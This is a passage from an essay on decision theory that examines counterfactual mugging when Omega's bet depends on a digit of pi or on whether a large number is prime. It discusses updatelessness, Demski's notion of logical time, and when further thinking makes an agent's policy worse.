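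The prior matters even more if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Nesov proposed this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* in September 2009. The 10,000th digit of pi is 8, and an even digit counts as tails, so Omega asks for $100.

Many people feel that a coin could have landed either way but that a digit of pi could not have been different. Leong later questioned this contrast, because if the universe is deterministic, the coin couldn't have landed differently either. You are uncertain about the coin because you lack information about the world, and about the digit because you lack the time or ability to calculate it.

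Omega's prediction is harder to define for a digit of pi than for a coin. If Omega uses the next digit, which is 5, it has to work out what you would do if 5 were even, or if pi were different. Nesov imagined that Omega has a copy of your mind as a program, finds the part that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces its answer with "even" and runs the rest.

A commenter asked whether Omega could do the same with the statement that 1 is even. There seems to be no single right way to change what you know to fit that statement, because so much of it depends on 1 being odd. The commenter suggested that Omega instead predict how you would reply if someone told you that the digit was even. This prediction has a definite answer, because Omega can run your program with those words as input. Leong used the same method to make a version of the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma with a digit of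 pi.

You also need to know how Omega chose the digit. If it picks positions at random, about half the digits will be odd and a policy of paying is worth about $4,950, as with a coin. If it looks for even digits before asking for money, payers always lose, even if Omega tells the truth about every digit. Witnesses could help by listing the positions Omega has used, which would show whether a reasonable share of the digits were odd.

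A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests that an updateful agent has a reason to pay in this version too, because when Omega says the digit is even, the agent may be in a computation that falsely represents an odd digit as even. The agent can't check the whole calculation in an instant, but it could check a short one quite soon. The argument also requires the agent to care about what happens outside the computation.

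### Practice in logical time

Demski's claim that all games are iterated comes from his 2018 essay, which uses the example of a chess player considering a bishop move. She plays out the game in her head, finds that she would lose in a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game never takes place, but her real move depends on it. In Demski's terms, she is later than that game in "logical time", an informal order in which each conclusion comes after the things it depends on.

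An agent can use smaller or similar problems in the same way, including the same problem faced by players who have had less time to think. Before you answer Omega about the 10,000th digit of pi, you could try out policies on ten practice muggings, using the first ten digits after the decimal point, which are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven are odd and three are even, so someone who pays when asked would get $70,000 and lose $300, while someone who refuses would get nothing.

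This kind of practice can change how people choose. Weber's players moved their guesses towards the equilibrium without getting any feedback. A chess player can trust the games she imagines because she knows how the pieces move. But in the muggings you imagine, Omega pays only because you assumed it does what the witnesses said. Imagining more of them can make you better at using the witnesses' information, but can't show you whether that information is correct.

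Practice doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Demski argued that agents who reason in logical time could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma by copying what the other did in similar imagined games. But he pointed out that almost any pattern of play can be stable in an iterated game, including one where both players nearly always betray each other. An agent might settle on paying Omega or refusing, depending on which imagined cases it considers first and what it learns from them.

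### When more thinking hurts

No amount of thinking changes the odds of a coin flip, but you may eventually be able to calculate a digit of pi. Suppose you always calculate the digit before you reply, and refuse to pay when it is even. Omega will predict this and give you nothing when the digit is odd. If Omega picks digits at random, you would have done better on average with a policy of paying without calculating.

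You lose by letting your reply depend on the digit, not by knowing it, since you could calculate it and pay anyway. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes this distinction and describes updatelessness as deciding in advance whether an act should depend on a piece of information.

An agent can also fix its policy too early. If it has hardly thought about anything, it may have absurd beliefs about numbers, money or Omega, and the policy that looks best may be terrible. Demski illustrates this with a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number at random. If it isn't prime, Omega asks you for $100. If it is prime, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid if it were not. Paying is the better policy if the chance of a prime is above about 0.99%, the same threshold as for heads on an unfair coin.

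If the number isn't prime but has no factor small enough to find quickly, which policy is better depends on how much you check before choosing.

| What you know about the number | Chance that it is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| It has 100 digits | 0.44% | Refuse |
| It is also odd | 0.87% | Refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.3% | Pay |
| It is also not divisible by 5 | 1.6% | Pay |
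| A full test shows that it isn't prime | 0% | Refuse |

Your choice changes twice, although every step is sound. The last step uses too much knowledge for an updateless agent, but none of the earlier rows is clearly the right place to stop. Demski found no clear line between thinking too little and thinking too much. The moment before the toss is an obvious starting point for a coin, but for a mathematical fact you have to choose one, and your choice can decide whether you pay.

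A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* found a further problem by modelling the agent as a program that searches for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs, Omega can find medium ones, and only a long proof reveals the digit. The agent finds a short proof that paying means losing $100 if the digit is even and getting $10,000 if it is odd, so it pays. But it can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate, so as far as it knows, Omega might be able to prove that the digit is odd. The statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would then be true of every agent, even one that refuses, and Omega would reward them all. The agent therefore can't work out what refusing would bring, and this is part of why it pays.

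Demski thought an agent could learn from experience that such digits are hard to calculate. Here too, testimony could replace experience, since mathematicians can tell you how much work it takes to calculate a distant digit. But you would have to decide when to listen to them, because they could also tell you the digit.

One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposed that an agent keep its prior about physical facts but update on logical ones. You would then pay when the bet depends on a coin flip, but refuse when it depends on a digit you have learned is even. This matches many people's intuitions about the two cases, but it also means giving up the $10,000 you would have received if the digit had been odd. Nesov thought that prize was no different from the one for heads.

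### Whether any problem is still one-shot

If thinking about similar problems counts as repetition, an agent that thinks will almost never face a one-shot problem in Demski's sense. Understanding Omega's offer requires working out what would happen under each policy for each result of the coin flip, which already means considering several muggings. The pure agent who "can do anything at all" would therefore have to be someone who has not yet understood the offer. Demski's claim may be true of that agent, but it does not apply to a person who has listened to the witnesses and followed the argument.

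The mugging is still one-shot in the sense that mattered to Leong. The sister who has been through twenty real muggings has probably collected about $100,000, while you earned nothing from the ten you imagined. You have practised the reasoning as she has, but your only real coin toss landed tails.
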